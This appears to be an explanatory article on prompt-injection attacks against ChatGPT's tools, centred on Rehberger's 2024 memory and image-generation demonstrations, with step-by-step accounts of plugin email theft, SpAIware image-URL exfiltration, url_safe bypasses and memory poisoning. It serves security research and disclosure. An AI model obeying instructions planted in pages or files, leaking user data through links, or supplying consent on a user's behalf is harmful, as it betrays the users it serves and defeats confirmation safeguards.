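# How web pages made ChatGPT use its tools without asking the user: Johann Rehberger's 2024 disclosure

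## Before May 2024: ChatGPT's tools and the plugin attacks of 2023

ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, writes its answers with a language model, a program trained to continue text. Since March 2023 OpenAI has connected the model to tools that open web pages, run code, search for flights or save notes about the user. In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT create images and change its stored notes without the user's approval. He had demonstrated the same weakness a year earlier with the plugins that outside companies built for ChatGPT. Most of the later argument about whether ChatGPT should ask users before it uses a tool began with those plugins.

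### How a tool call works

A language model cannot open a web page or send an email by itself. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the plugin launch, explains that a model can only "emit text" and that another process has to act on any instructions in that text. A tool call is such an instruction, written by the model in a fixed format and carried out by the surrounding software.

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Boston. The model has no weather data, so it writes the name of a function, the place and the unit of temperature in a format that a program can read. OpenAI's current developer guide describes the full sequence. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, and the application runs the matching code. The application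 then sends the model the question and tool definitions again, along with the call and its result, and the model uses them to write its answer. Because the application runs the code, it can refuse a call or hold it until the user agrees, whatever the model has written.

The context is all the text the model reads before it answers: the system instructions, any stored memories, the user's messages and whatever the tools have returned. Plugins added a lot of text written by third parties, and Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) describe in *LLM Platform Security* how it got there. Each plugin's developer wrote a description for the model, separate from the one for users. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT placed that description in the context, along with the operations listed in the developer's technical specification for the plugin. The model used the description to decide whether the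 user's message called for the plugin, and the specification to work out what data to send. The plugin's reply also entered the context, and the model interpreted it before the user saw anything.

### Why text on a page can work as an instruction

Nothing in the model's context reliably marks who wrote what. David C compares the problem to database attacks in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker can sometimes type a database command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database treats whatever arrives through the form as data. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and have no separate channel for commands. Developers can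 make attacks harder by training a model to favour the user's instructions or by labelling outside text as data, but neither method creates a boundary that the software enforces.

This matters most for untrusted content, which is text or images controlled by someone other than the user or the developer. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker places in such content and that the model follows as if the user had given them. The attacker does not need access to the victim's chat. The paper compares processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. In one test, the researchers used text invisible to human readers to steer Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran in a browser sidebar and could read the open page.

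OpenAI knew of the danger before launch. Its launch announcement reported that testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to perform prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. As one precaution, OpenAI limited its own browsing tool to GET requests, which ask a server for data, whereas POST and several other types of web request submit or change something. The limit kept the tool from filling in forms, and OpenAI said that it reduced the risks but did not eliminate them. Some risk remained partly because a GET request also sends information to the server, in the address it requests.

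### The flight search and the stolen email

The first demonstration was close to harmless. In Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins: Data Exfiltration via Images & Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a user has ChatGPT read a web page, and ChatGPT follows instructions in the page's text to search for flights through the travel company Expedia's plugin, even though the user had not asked for flights.

A journalist got the same result for the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* by adding an instruction to the end of a copy of one of the site's articles and asking ChatGPT to summarise it. WebPilot, a plugin that fetches web pages, produced a correct summary. ChatGPT then said it would plan the user's trip to Hawaii, launched Expedia and offered three flights with booking links. It bought nothing, since the user would still have had to choose and book a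 flight. According to the article, injections may work only half the time or less, though a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who reaches many users.

On 19 May 2023 Rehberger showed what the technique could do with a more powerful plugin. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working example he had seen of an injection that took private data out through ChatGPT's plugins. The plugin belonged to Zapier, a company that links thousands of online services so that an event in one can trigger an action in another. Rehberger lays out the attack in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*:

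1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page. The attacker need not own the page; control over some of the text on it is enough.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to read the page, and WebPilot brings its text into the context.
3. The model follows the attacker's instructions.
4. It calls Zapier to fetch the user's latest email, then condenses the email into about 20 words and encodes them so that they fit into a web address.
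5. It attaches the encoded summary to the address of a server that the attacker controls.
6. It calls WebPilot to open that address, and the request delivers the summary to the attacker.

Security specialists call a program in ChatGPT's position a confused deputy because an outsider can trick it into using its legitimate authority for the outsider's ends. In a familiar example, a malicious page causes a web browser to send a command to the user's home router, which may accept the command because it comes from inside the home network. Engineers call this cross-site request forgery, and Rehberger named his variant Cross Plugin Request Forgery.

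The email attack relied on permissions the user had already granted. *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future*, Knoop's interview with Asplund, describes how this worked. When installing the plugin, the user approved ChatGPT's access to their Zapier data in a pop-up window, then chose which actions to expose. After that, ChatGPT sent Zapier an instruction in plain language, a second language model at Zapier turned it into a request to Gmail, and Zapier signed the request with the user's key. Knoop said the company had designed the process to keep users in control. But the user had consented in advance to a kind of action. When the request for the email arrived, it came from the right account with the right permissions, and Zapier could not tell that a stranger's web page had prompted it.

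### Confirmation outside the chat

Thacker (2023), another security researcher, quotes the question Rehberger asked OpenAI when he publicized the attack: "Why no human in the loop?" Rehberger added that a human check would at least mitigate the request forgery. This claim is limited but fair, because a confirmation step can stop the resulting call from running even though it doesn't stop a model from following a stranger's instructions.

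Zapier responded promptly by requiring an authenticated confirmation, meaning one tied to proof of the user's identity. A question inside the chat would have been much weaker because, according to Embrace the Red, an attacker who controls the model can have it click any link in the conversation, including a confirmation link. ChatGPT did sometimes ask for permission on its own, but an attacker can persuade it not to, and Rehberger had included a line in his injected text to discourage it from asking.

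Developers ran into the same difficulty without an attacker. In *Implementing User Confirmation Flow in ChatGPT Plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes a plugin that would start an expensive operation only if the request contained a phrase of consent from the user, such as "go for it". The developer had told ChatGPT not to supply the phrase itself, but it occasionally did. A stricter format solved the problem for that developer, but when another tried much the same thing, the model still filled in the consent.

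### A rule without much enforcement

In June 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown how untrusted data from a tool could make a model take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. According to the guidance that Rehberger quotes in Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, OpenAI would also reject any plugin submitted to its store that did not enforce user confirmation before taking an action. The rule seems to have been modeled on Zapier. In another forum thread, *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, a reply to Dariel lists what appear to be the review criteria and points to Zapier as the example to follow.

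Rehberger doubted that anyone was applying the rule. He downloaded the descriptions of all 445 approved plugins and found that 51 used OAuth, a standard by which a user lets one service act on their account at another. These were the plugins most likely to reach private data or act in the user's name. He "sampled a few" and found more that were open to the attack, which means some plugins had passed review without the protection the rule required. He does not say how many he tried or how many were vulnerable, so the rate is unknown. Iqbal and colleagues, who examined 268 plugins that summer, also concluded from developers' experience and online anecdotes that OpenAI was not fully enforcing its restrictions.

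Rehberger's main example was Chat with Code, a plugin that worked with the user's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store their code. A malicious page could make ChatGPT switch all of the user's private repositories (code folders) to public. He wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little or no response, and had been writing to plugin developers one by one. He wanted OpenAI to fix the problem in ChatGPT itself, so that users would not have to rely on each developer to be careful.

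An accident led OpenAI to remove the Chat with Code plugin. A user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had unexpectedly posted an issue (a public note about a problem) on GitHub while the plugin was switched on. The report reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and a few hours later OpenAI took the plugin down because it didn't require user confirmation. Rehberger, who recounts this in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, noted that other plugins remained vulnerable.

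Iqbal and colleagues received a more formal answer from OpenAI when they reported their findings. The company thanked them but judged that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. It referred them to a different channel for reporting faults in the model itself, such as ignoring instructions. Injection attacks don't fit this division well, because they need both a model that follows the wrong text and software that runs the resulting call without asking the user.

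### The consequential flag

Plugins later gave way to Actions, which connect outside services to GPTs, the customized versions of ChatGPT that users can build. Here OpenAI did put a confirmation step into its own software. The builder of an Action writes a specification listing the operations that ChatGPT may request, and can attach to each one a setting called `x-openai-isConsequential`. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* define it as follows:

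- If the setting is true, ChatGPT must ask the user for confirmation every time before the operation runs, and it offers no "always allow" button.
- If it is false, ChatGPT shows the "always allow" button.
- If the builder leaves it out, ChatGPT treats every GET operation as false and every other operation as true.

In a to-do list service, for example, reading the list is a GET request. If the builder leaves the setting out, the user sees the "always allow" button and, after clicking it once, need not approve further readings. Adding an item is a POST request, so ChatGPT asks each time. The builder can reverse either default. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the same setting, and Microsoft explains that Copilot asks by default whether the value is true or false, and that the setting only decides whether the user may turn the question off. A value of false therefore does not by itself let the operation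 run unasked.

The defaults are based on the idea that changing things is riskier than reading them. That is reasonable for a to-do list, but less so for an attack like the one on Zapier, which did its harm by reading an email and then opening a web address, without altering anything in the user's mailbox. Embrace the Red points out that reading is also a risk with plugins in general, because ChatGPT has several ways to send what it has read to an attacker's server.

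### The memory tool

The setting also covers only operations that outside builders describe, not OpenAI's own tools. In February 2024, OpenAI began testing one such tool, memory, with a small share of its users. It saves facts about the user for later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the user can ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself", for instance that they own a coffee shop or have a toddler who loves jellyfish. The user can view and delete saved facts in the settings, or tell ChatGPT to forget them. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it.

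ChatGPT saves memories through an ordinary tool call. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, got ChatGPT to print its system instructions and found a tool named "bio". To save a fact, the model sends bio a message containing the text to keep. The software then places that text in the context of future conversations. ChatGPT was designed to save facts without asking the user, since it could not pick up details on its own if it had to ask about each one.

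An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the conversation that contains it, but a saved memory carries over into later ones. A year before OpenAI's memory tool existed, Greshake and colleagues had listed copying an injection into a model's memory as one way an attacker could keep control across sessions.

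## May 2024: web pages that made ChatGPT draw images and change its memory

On 29 April 2024, OpenAI made ChatGPT's memory tool available to all subscribers of its paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, outside Europe and Korea (Thurrott, 2024). Rehberger published two posts about his tests of the tool in May. At the time of the first, he could easily change ChatGPT's memories through documents and images, but only occasionally through web pages. By the second, he had web pages that changed them almost every time.

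Sources disagree about the date of the memory demonstration. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American research organisation, gives February 2024, which is almost certainly too early. OpenAI began its small trial of memory that month. Rehberger's timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* puts his report to OpenAI in May. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024), listed in June, cites both posts, so they were online by then.

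### Three routes to the memory tool

In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, Rehberger first asked ChatGPT to remember that he liked cookies. The model called the memory tool, and the notice "Memory updated" appeared above the answer. Clicking on the notice showed what had changed. He did not have to use the tool's internal name, "bio". He then tried three ways of getting someone else's text into the conversation: a document in cloud storage, an uploaded image and a web page.

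Rehberger succeeded with a Google Doc that contained a list of things to remember. He had noticed only the day before that ChatGPT could open files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive during a chat. When he referred to the document in a conversation, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory, and it used the memories in a new conversation. In a longer version, which he recorded on video, he hid the instructions inside a larger document. He stored dozens of false memories at once and found that a simple injection could also delete all of the user's memories. MITRE points out that a shared document exposes everyone who refers to it in ChatGPT.

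Instructions in images also worked. In the first demonstration Rehberger got running, he asked ChatGPT to analyse an uploaded picture, and the model saved memories that the picture's instructions called for.

Injection through web pages was harder. ChatGPT fetched the test page from Rehberger's server and received its text, but it did not call the memory tool. A year earlier, this kind of injection had been very easy, so he suspected that OpenAI had quietly added some protection. Other security researchers later told him they had seen the same change.

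Rehberger got past it with two kinds of wording. The first, which he called tool chaining, asked for two things together. He had noticed that ChatGPT quite often obeyed a page's instructions to create an image, so he added a request to remember that the user liked ice cream and cookies. This worked "at least 2-3 times".

The second kind, delayed execution, spreads the attack over several turns of the conversation. The page's text ties the tool call to a trigger, such as a word the user is likely to type later. Rehberger had already used the method on Gemini, Google's chatbot. According to MITRE, Google stopped Gemini from calling tools that had access to sensitive information in the same turn that untrusted content arrived. Rehberger got around this by writing instructions that took effect in the next turn. The method worked a few times on ChatGPT, but he called it "flaky".

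### Where the protection lay

Rehberger had at first expected to find a rule in the software. Such a rule could simply block all further tool calls in a conversation once ChatGPT has opened a web page. The software would apply it whatever the model wrote, so an attacker could not get around it by rewording the page. OpenAI did enforce some limits of this type. When Rehberger tested whether an injection could trap ChatGPT in an endless loop of tool calls, ChatGPT stopped after ten (Rehberger, 2024, *Trust No AI*).

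Rewording did help with the memory tool, so Rehberger concluded that no such rule existed. He thought the protection was possibly only in the language model's behaviour, which clever prompting could get around.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is good. A single success is enough to show that ChatGPT was not completely barred from using tools after browsing, and Rehberger had several. Chance is unlikely to explain them because the saved memory matched the text on the page, although Embrace The Red warns that ChatGPT sometimes calls tools at random.

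It is much less clear what had stopped the earlier attempts. OpenAI could have trained the model to distrust web pages, changed its system instructions or added a filter. A narrower software rule might also explain it, such as one that blocked a memory call only when it came directly after browsing. The protection seems to have been specific to browsing, since a model that had learned to distrust all outside text would presumably have resisted the Google Doc too. Rehberger did not understand why OpenAI had left documents and images unprotected.

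Rehberger said his guess was that OpenAI used a second language model to check whether a query or a response contained instructions. The security company Tenable, which first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, later found that ChatGPT handed browsing over to a separate model called SearchGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* explains that this model reads the pages and has no access to the user's memories. The finding doesn't confirm Rehberger's guess, because it concerns a later version of ChatGPT and because isolating the model that reads pages is a different design from checking text for instructions.

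### Pages that worked almost every time

Rehberger returned to ChatGPT's browsing feature in Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*. He had built several test pages using what he called minor prompting tricks. Anyone with access to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, could try them by pasting a page's address into a new chat. One page made ChatGPT create an image with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and another made it create an image based on the user's stored memories. Others made it add or delete memories.

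Rehberger wrote the instructions on these pages in ordinary language, without special tokens or an automated search for wording that would defeat the model. He led the model to the tool call indirectly and framed the request to delete memories as a challenge.

He reported that the memory pages worked "close to 100%" of the time. One page for adding memories could fail if the user already had some stored, so he offered a more reliable alternative for that case. He didn't say how many attempts he had made, so the figure is one researcher's impression of pages he had written himself. He also limited it to "at the moment", since OpenAI could change the model or its protections at any time. The figure does show that the difficulty he had met in the first post was easy to overcome, because he went from two or three successes to near certainty by changing the words on a page.

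The test behind the "close to 100%" figure also favoured the attack. The user pasted an address and asked for nothing else, so the model had no other task. In a real attack, the user would more likely want something from the page, such as a summary, and the attacker's text would be only a small part of the page. The plugin attacks of 2023 and Rehberger's hidden instructions in the Google Doc had succeeded under those conditions.

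### From a pasted address to a picture of the user's memories

The page that drew on stored memories shows most clearly how the parts fit together:

1. The user pastes the address of the page into a new chat.
2. The model writes a tool call to open the address. The software fetches the page and returns its text.
3. The text enters the context, which already holds the system instructions, the user's message and the user's stored memories.
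4. The model follows the page's instructions. It writes a second tool call, this time to the image generator, with a description of a picture based on the memories.
5. The software runs the call without asking the user.
6. The picture appears in the chat.

The user's memories were already in ChatGPT's context when it read the web page. Rehberger had ChatGPT print its system instructions and found the memories in a section at the end, and Tenable later described the same arrangement. The attacker therefore did not need to call the memory tool or know what was stored, and could refer to the memories in general terms and let the model fill in the details.

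Rehberger explained that the page, the user's words, the system instructions and the memories all lay within the same trust boundary, meaning that the software did nothing to separate a stranger's text from the private information the model could use in responding to it. A confirmation step on the memory tool would not have prevented this demonstration, which neither saved nor deleted memories. The software would have had to ask the user before calling the image generator, or keep the memories out of the context while the model read the page.

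### What the user saw

The main sign of an attack on memory was the "Memory updated" notice, which OpenAI had added only in April, after feedback from its trial. Users could click on the notice to inspect the new entries and delete any false ones, and Rehberger advised them to do so whenever it appeared.

The notice had two weaknesses as a safeguard. It was the same whether the user or a web page had prompted the change, so users could easily mistake a change prompted by a page for ChatGPT's normal saving of details. It also appeared after the tool had run. Schwartzman makes this objection to a similar feature, a small box showing that ChatGPT had opened a web address. Users could easily overlook the box, and by the time they saw it the request had already gone out. A late notice still lets the user remove a false memory, although the memory may influence answers until then. It is of little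 use after a deletion, because the user would presumably have to tell ChatGPT everything again.

### What harm the demonstrations showed

An unwanted picture does almost no damage. The first image page mattered because it proved that a page's author could start a tool the user had not asked for. The picture based on memories was more troubling, and Rehberger warned that ChatGPT might put personal information into it. But it appeared only in the user's own chat, so this was not data exfiltration.

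Adding memories had a greater effect. Rehberger used the Google Doc to show that false entries carried over into new conversations, where they could affect answers on unrelated subjects long after the user had forgotten the document. His examples were harmless, but the damage would depend on what an attacker stored, and he mentioned misinformation, bias and instructions. *Trust No AI* describes a later attack in which Rehberger planted a memory that made ChatGPT refuse to answer any further questions. Deleting memories caused an immediate loss, though for most people in 2024 it would have been small.

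Neither post showed an attacker stealing anything. Rehberger wrote in September that his earlier account had focused on misinformation, scams and attacker-controlled answers, and that he had not yet shared how to combine false memories with data theft.

Schwartzman found one way of getting information out. OpenAI tried to prevent leaks through web addresses by having ChatGPT open an address only if it appeared word for word in the prompt, so an attacker could not, for example, have the model add the user's age to the end of an address. Schwartzman instead listed several complete addresses, one for each age range, and instructed ChatGPT to open the one that matched the user. The attacker could tell the user's age range by seeing which address was visited. A longer list gives a more exact answer, and an attacker who can repeat the attack can halve the range each time.

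Schwartzman hid these instructions in a long piece of code that the user pasted into the chat. The result shows that text from a stranger could make ChatGPT act on information it had about the user, but because the text was pasted, it isn't an independent test of Rehberger's web pages. Schwartzman also proposed using ChatGPT's memory to prepare the theft. A first injection would make ChatGPT save the user's age if it ever came up, and a second, perhaps a month later, would extract it.

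Neither of Rehberger's posts gives any sign that anyone had used these techniques against a real victim. MITRE lists the memory demonstration as an "exercise", a label it also gives to other researchers' tests. It reserves "incident" for cases such as criminals using stolen passwords to run up bills on cloud-hosted models.

### Why custom actions had a confirmation step and memory did not

Custom GPTs already had a partial remedy, the `x-openai-isConsequential` setting, which can make ChatGPT ask the user before it runs an action. In the second post, Rehberger welcomed the setting because it put the user in control, but he thought the confirmation prompt should show more clearly what the action would do.

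The setting did not apply to browsing, image generation or memory, because OpenAI decided when those tools would run. Rehberger says OpenAI chose not to add a confirmation step for memory. The most likely reason is convenience. OpenAI may also have thought the stakes were too low to require confirmation. Its example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room, and saving a note about ice cream seems trivial by comparison.

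The to-do list in the same documentation is a closer comparison, because saving a memory is much like adding an item to that list. If an outside company had offered memory as an action and kept the default setting, ChatGPT would have asked the user before saving anything. Asking is arguably more important for memory, since a saved line carries over into later conversations.

Injection is a problem even when OpenAI built the tool. The memory tool worked exactly as OpenAI had built it, but a web page's author could make ChatGPT use it. ChatGPT was therefore as much a confused deputy with OpenAI's tools as it had been with Zapier's. There is still good reason to be more careful with outside services, because OpenAI can vouch only for its own tools.

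Rehberger was surprised that OpenAI had not dealt with this in its built-in tools, especially when it added memory. He had raised the general problem with the company a year earlier. By the time he published the first post, OpenAI had closed his report on memory, classing it as a "model safety issue".

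## How OpenAI handled the reports, 2024 to 2026

The label "model safety issue" mattered because OpenAI handled safety and security reports separately. In April 2023 it had opened a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws (OpenAI, 2023). TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the terms, under which OpenAI would not pay for problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. OpenAI said model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often needed substantial research. It asked researchers to report them on a separate form so that it could use the reports to improve the model.

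### Safety or security

If those terms still applied in May 2024, OpenAI had a reasonable case. The memory tool had worked as designed. The fault was that the model followed a stranger's instructions, and OpenAI could not patch that in the ordinary way, as Rehberger had shown when his reworded pages succeeded. Users could also see and delete the false memories.

Rehberger objected on Embrace The Red that the attack clearly affected the integrity of the stored memories and all future conversations. Security specialists usually ask whether an attacker can read private data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or stop people from using a system (availability). An attacker who can add memories to someone else's account, or delete them all, has violated its integrity, regardless of the memories' content.

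Rehberger had the stronger argument. Anyone could verify the impact by comparing the list of memories before and after the attack. OpenAI could also have changed the software around the model without solving the model's vulnerability to malicious instructions. For example, after storing dozens of false memories at once, Rehberger suggested limiting how many ChatGPT could add at a time.

OpenAI later adopted a definition of security close to Rehberger's. Its November 2025 policy on publicly cataloguing vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2025) covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy still excludes model safety problems, such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). A planted memory is closer to the flaws the policy covers than to a hallucination or a jailbreak, though a policy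 from 2025 can't show how OpenAI's staff reasoned in 2024.

Rehberger disputed the label again in *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, the Embrace The Red post about the planted memory that made ChatGPT refuse all further questions. This was an attack on availability, because the user couldn't use ChatGPT in any new conversation until they removed the memory. But the attack that led to a fix was on confidentiality.

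### How an image carried data out

The leak used in that attack existed before the memory tool. ChatGPT can include an image in an answer by writing the image's web address in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. The app then fetches the image without the user clicking anything. An attacker's instructions can make the model include an image, possibly an invisible one, whose address points to the attacker's server and ends with the user's data. When the app requests the image, it sends the data to the attacker.

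Rehberger reported this to OpenAI by email in early April 2023, before the bug bounty opened, but OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed it that May with a Content-Security-Policy header, which limits where a page can load images from.

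OpenAI introduced a check named url_safe in December 2023. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that the ChatGPT web app sent each image address to an OpenAI server before displaying the image. If the server classified the address as unsafe, the app did not fetch the image. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Rehberger gave each of the 26 letters and ten digits its own image address and found that nine of the 36 passed, and he could still spell out "hi" with one request per letter.

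The check also worked only if the app requested it from the server, which the iPhone app did not do. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the solution "half-baked" and noted that iPhone users were still exposed. Rehberger suggested running the check on OpenAI's servers, where it would protect every app. OpenAI kept the existing design, and its new macOS and Android apps had the same vulnerability in 2024.

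### SpAIware

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the image leak with a planted memory. He named it SpAIware. On Embrace The Red he describes how it worked in the macOS app:

1. The user has ChatGPT read a web page or document containing the attacker's instructions.
2. The model follows them and calls the memory tool. The tool saves a new instruction, which tells ChatGPT to put an image in its answers and the user's data in the image's address.
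3. The software places this memory in the context of every new conversation.
4. The user asks about something else, and the model adds the image to its answer.
5. The app fetches the image, and the attacker's server receives what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied.

Because the planted memory carried over to later conversations, a single page could expose everything the user discussed afterwards. Rehberger added that an attacker could technically use the same connection to update the planted instructions. His injected text stopped working in July, but he found a way around whatever had changed.

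OpenAI fixed the leak in September with version 1.2024.247 of the app, which could no longer send messages to outside servers through images. The first half of the attack still worked, and Rehberger said that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories.

The May and June reports relied on the same weakness, but the attack in the June report sent private conversations to a stranger's server. It also involved a specific bug that OpenAI could fix, since the macOS app lacked a check that the web app already had. These two differences probably explain why OpenAI treated the reports differently. But the fix left users dependent on url_safe. Anyone who found another way to get data out could combine it with a planted memory, and by the end of 2024 both Rehberger and Tenable had found ways around url_safe.

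### A separate model for reading pages

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that url_safe accepted every address at bing.com, including the links in Bing's search results, which redirect to other sites. An attacker can't add data to these links because they are fixed, so Tenable's researchers had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then spelled out the stolen information by loading the matching links in order.

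They also bypassed the separation between ChatGPT and SearchGPT, the model that reads web pages for it. SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories, which should limit the damage from a malicious page because there is nothing private for SearchGPT to leak. But SearchGPT's findings still enter ChatGPT's context.

Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) shows how the researchers used that report. They left instructions in the comment section of a test blog and asked ChatGPT to summarize the post. SearchGPT followed the instructions and ended its output with instructions for ChatGPT, which ChatGPT then followed. In one version, ChatGPT saved a memory that made it leak private information in every later response. A display bug helped hide the attack. If the injected text was on the opening line of a code block, the user saw only the first word after the opening marks.

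Tenable built a site about a team called LLM Ninjas that served the injected text only to SearchGPT. Asking ChatGPT about the team was enough to trigger the attack, so the user did not have to choose the malicious page. Separating the two models would have protected the user better if SearchGPT could return only certain kinds of information, since a summary in ordinary language can contain instructions as easily as the original page can.

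When Tenable tried to report the memory attack, OpenAI repeatedly referred it to the bug bounty website, which Tenable said it could not use. A staff member later confirmed that Tenable had the right address. Tenable sent the full report on 30 December 2024. Its published timeline lists six requests for an update between January and March 2025, and no replies.

It is unclear whether this route still works. Tenable's advisory lists no solution, but its timeline ends in March 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2026. In November 2025 Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities it found, and that several of the attacks still worked in ChatGPT 5. However, it demonstrated the memory attack on the older GPT-4o.

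### A rule for the memory tool

OpenAI eventually restricted the memory tool. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, which covers attacks the security company reported in September 2025, describes a rule for Connectors, the feature that links ChatGPT to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Once ChatGPT had used a Connector, it could not use memory in the same chat. Rehberger had looked for this kind of rule in May 2024 and found none. The rule weakens the case for having called his report a model safety issue, because OpenAI had found a specific change that addressed part of the problem.

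The rule still let ChatGPT use memory first and a Connector afterwards, and a file that the user shared directly could still change memories. Radware used such a file to save two instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to read a particular email from the attacker and carry out its instructions. It was also to save any sensitive information the user shared. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without any data leaving the account. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, but Radware does not say whether the fix stopped files from changing memories or only blocked the data theft.

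### Memory in late 2026

OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT remembers things, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 4 June in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the original tool wrote memories during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. The new system works in the background, draws on many past conversations and keeps revising what it has learned. Users can review a summary, and some can still switch back to the older list of saved memories.

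OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, explains how to correct or remove remembered information but describes no step in which the user approves it before ChatGPT remembers it. OpenAI says the older saved memories feature notifies the user when ChatGPT saves or updates a memory. The newer summary may omit some of what ChatGPT remembers. Temporary chats do not create or update memories, so they are a sensible choice for reading a doubtful page.

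The new design might make a planted memory harder to trace. A background process could pick up an attacker's text from an old conversation without the "Memory updated" notice that warned users in 2024. Memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so an email might have the same effect. These are possibilities rather than demonstrated attacks on the new system. But recent models still have the general weakness. Promptfoo's *Hidden in Memory* (2026) summarizes experiments in which outside content planted false memories in AI assistants, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 among the affected models.

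Users may also have difficulty telling a false memory from an ordinary one, because it is common to find entries they don't remember asking for. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking.

Companies have begun trying to exploit AI memory for advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one of these buttons sends the assistant a ready-made prompt that tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls these attempts memory poisoning attacks. Although the attacks steal nothing, they let an outsider change what the assistant remembers about its user, which is the harm Rehberger described in 2024.

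### Safe Url

OpenAI's general position has moved closer to Rehberger's. In OpenAI's post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu assume that some attacks will succeed. They compare an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's systems cap the refunds. Similarly, they write that potentially dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive data "should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards". They cite an April 2023 article by Rehberger when describing early injection attacks.

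According to Shadwell and Spânu, most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT fail because its training leads it to refuse. To stop the rest, OpenAI uses Safe Url, a stronger form of the url_safe check that Rehberger dates to around August 2025. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the method. A crawler, a program that explores the public web, records the addresses it finds without access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT automatically opens an address, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, it is unlikely to contain the user's private data, and ChatGPT can open it. If not, the software either tells the model to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

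OpenAI chose to check exact addresses because a list of trusted sites fails when one of those sites redirects visitors elsewhere, as Bing did in Tenable's attack. Rehberger called the new check a significant improvement but did not consider the problem solved. An attacker could still take 36 pages already in the index, assign a letter or digit to each, and have ChatGPT open them in sequence. A fairly large blog probably has enough pages for this. He proposed stopping ChatGPT from opening the same address twice in a session, to make sending repeated letters harder.

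In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) described another way for data to leak, through ChatGPT's preview of HTML, the code that web pages are written in. A flaw in the preview could let crafted content bypass the restrictions of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and leak chat data. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

Safe Url does little against false memories because it applies when ChatGPT is about to send information to a third party, and saving a memory sends nothing out. Shadwell and Spânu include "interacting with a tool" among the actions that can become dangerous when combined with untrusted content. That seems to cover saving a memory, but they describe no check for it.

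### Would the 2024 demonstrations earn a reward?

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of harm but may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can move reports between this programme and its older security programme, so a report like Rehberger's no longer has to be closed because of how it is classified.

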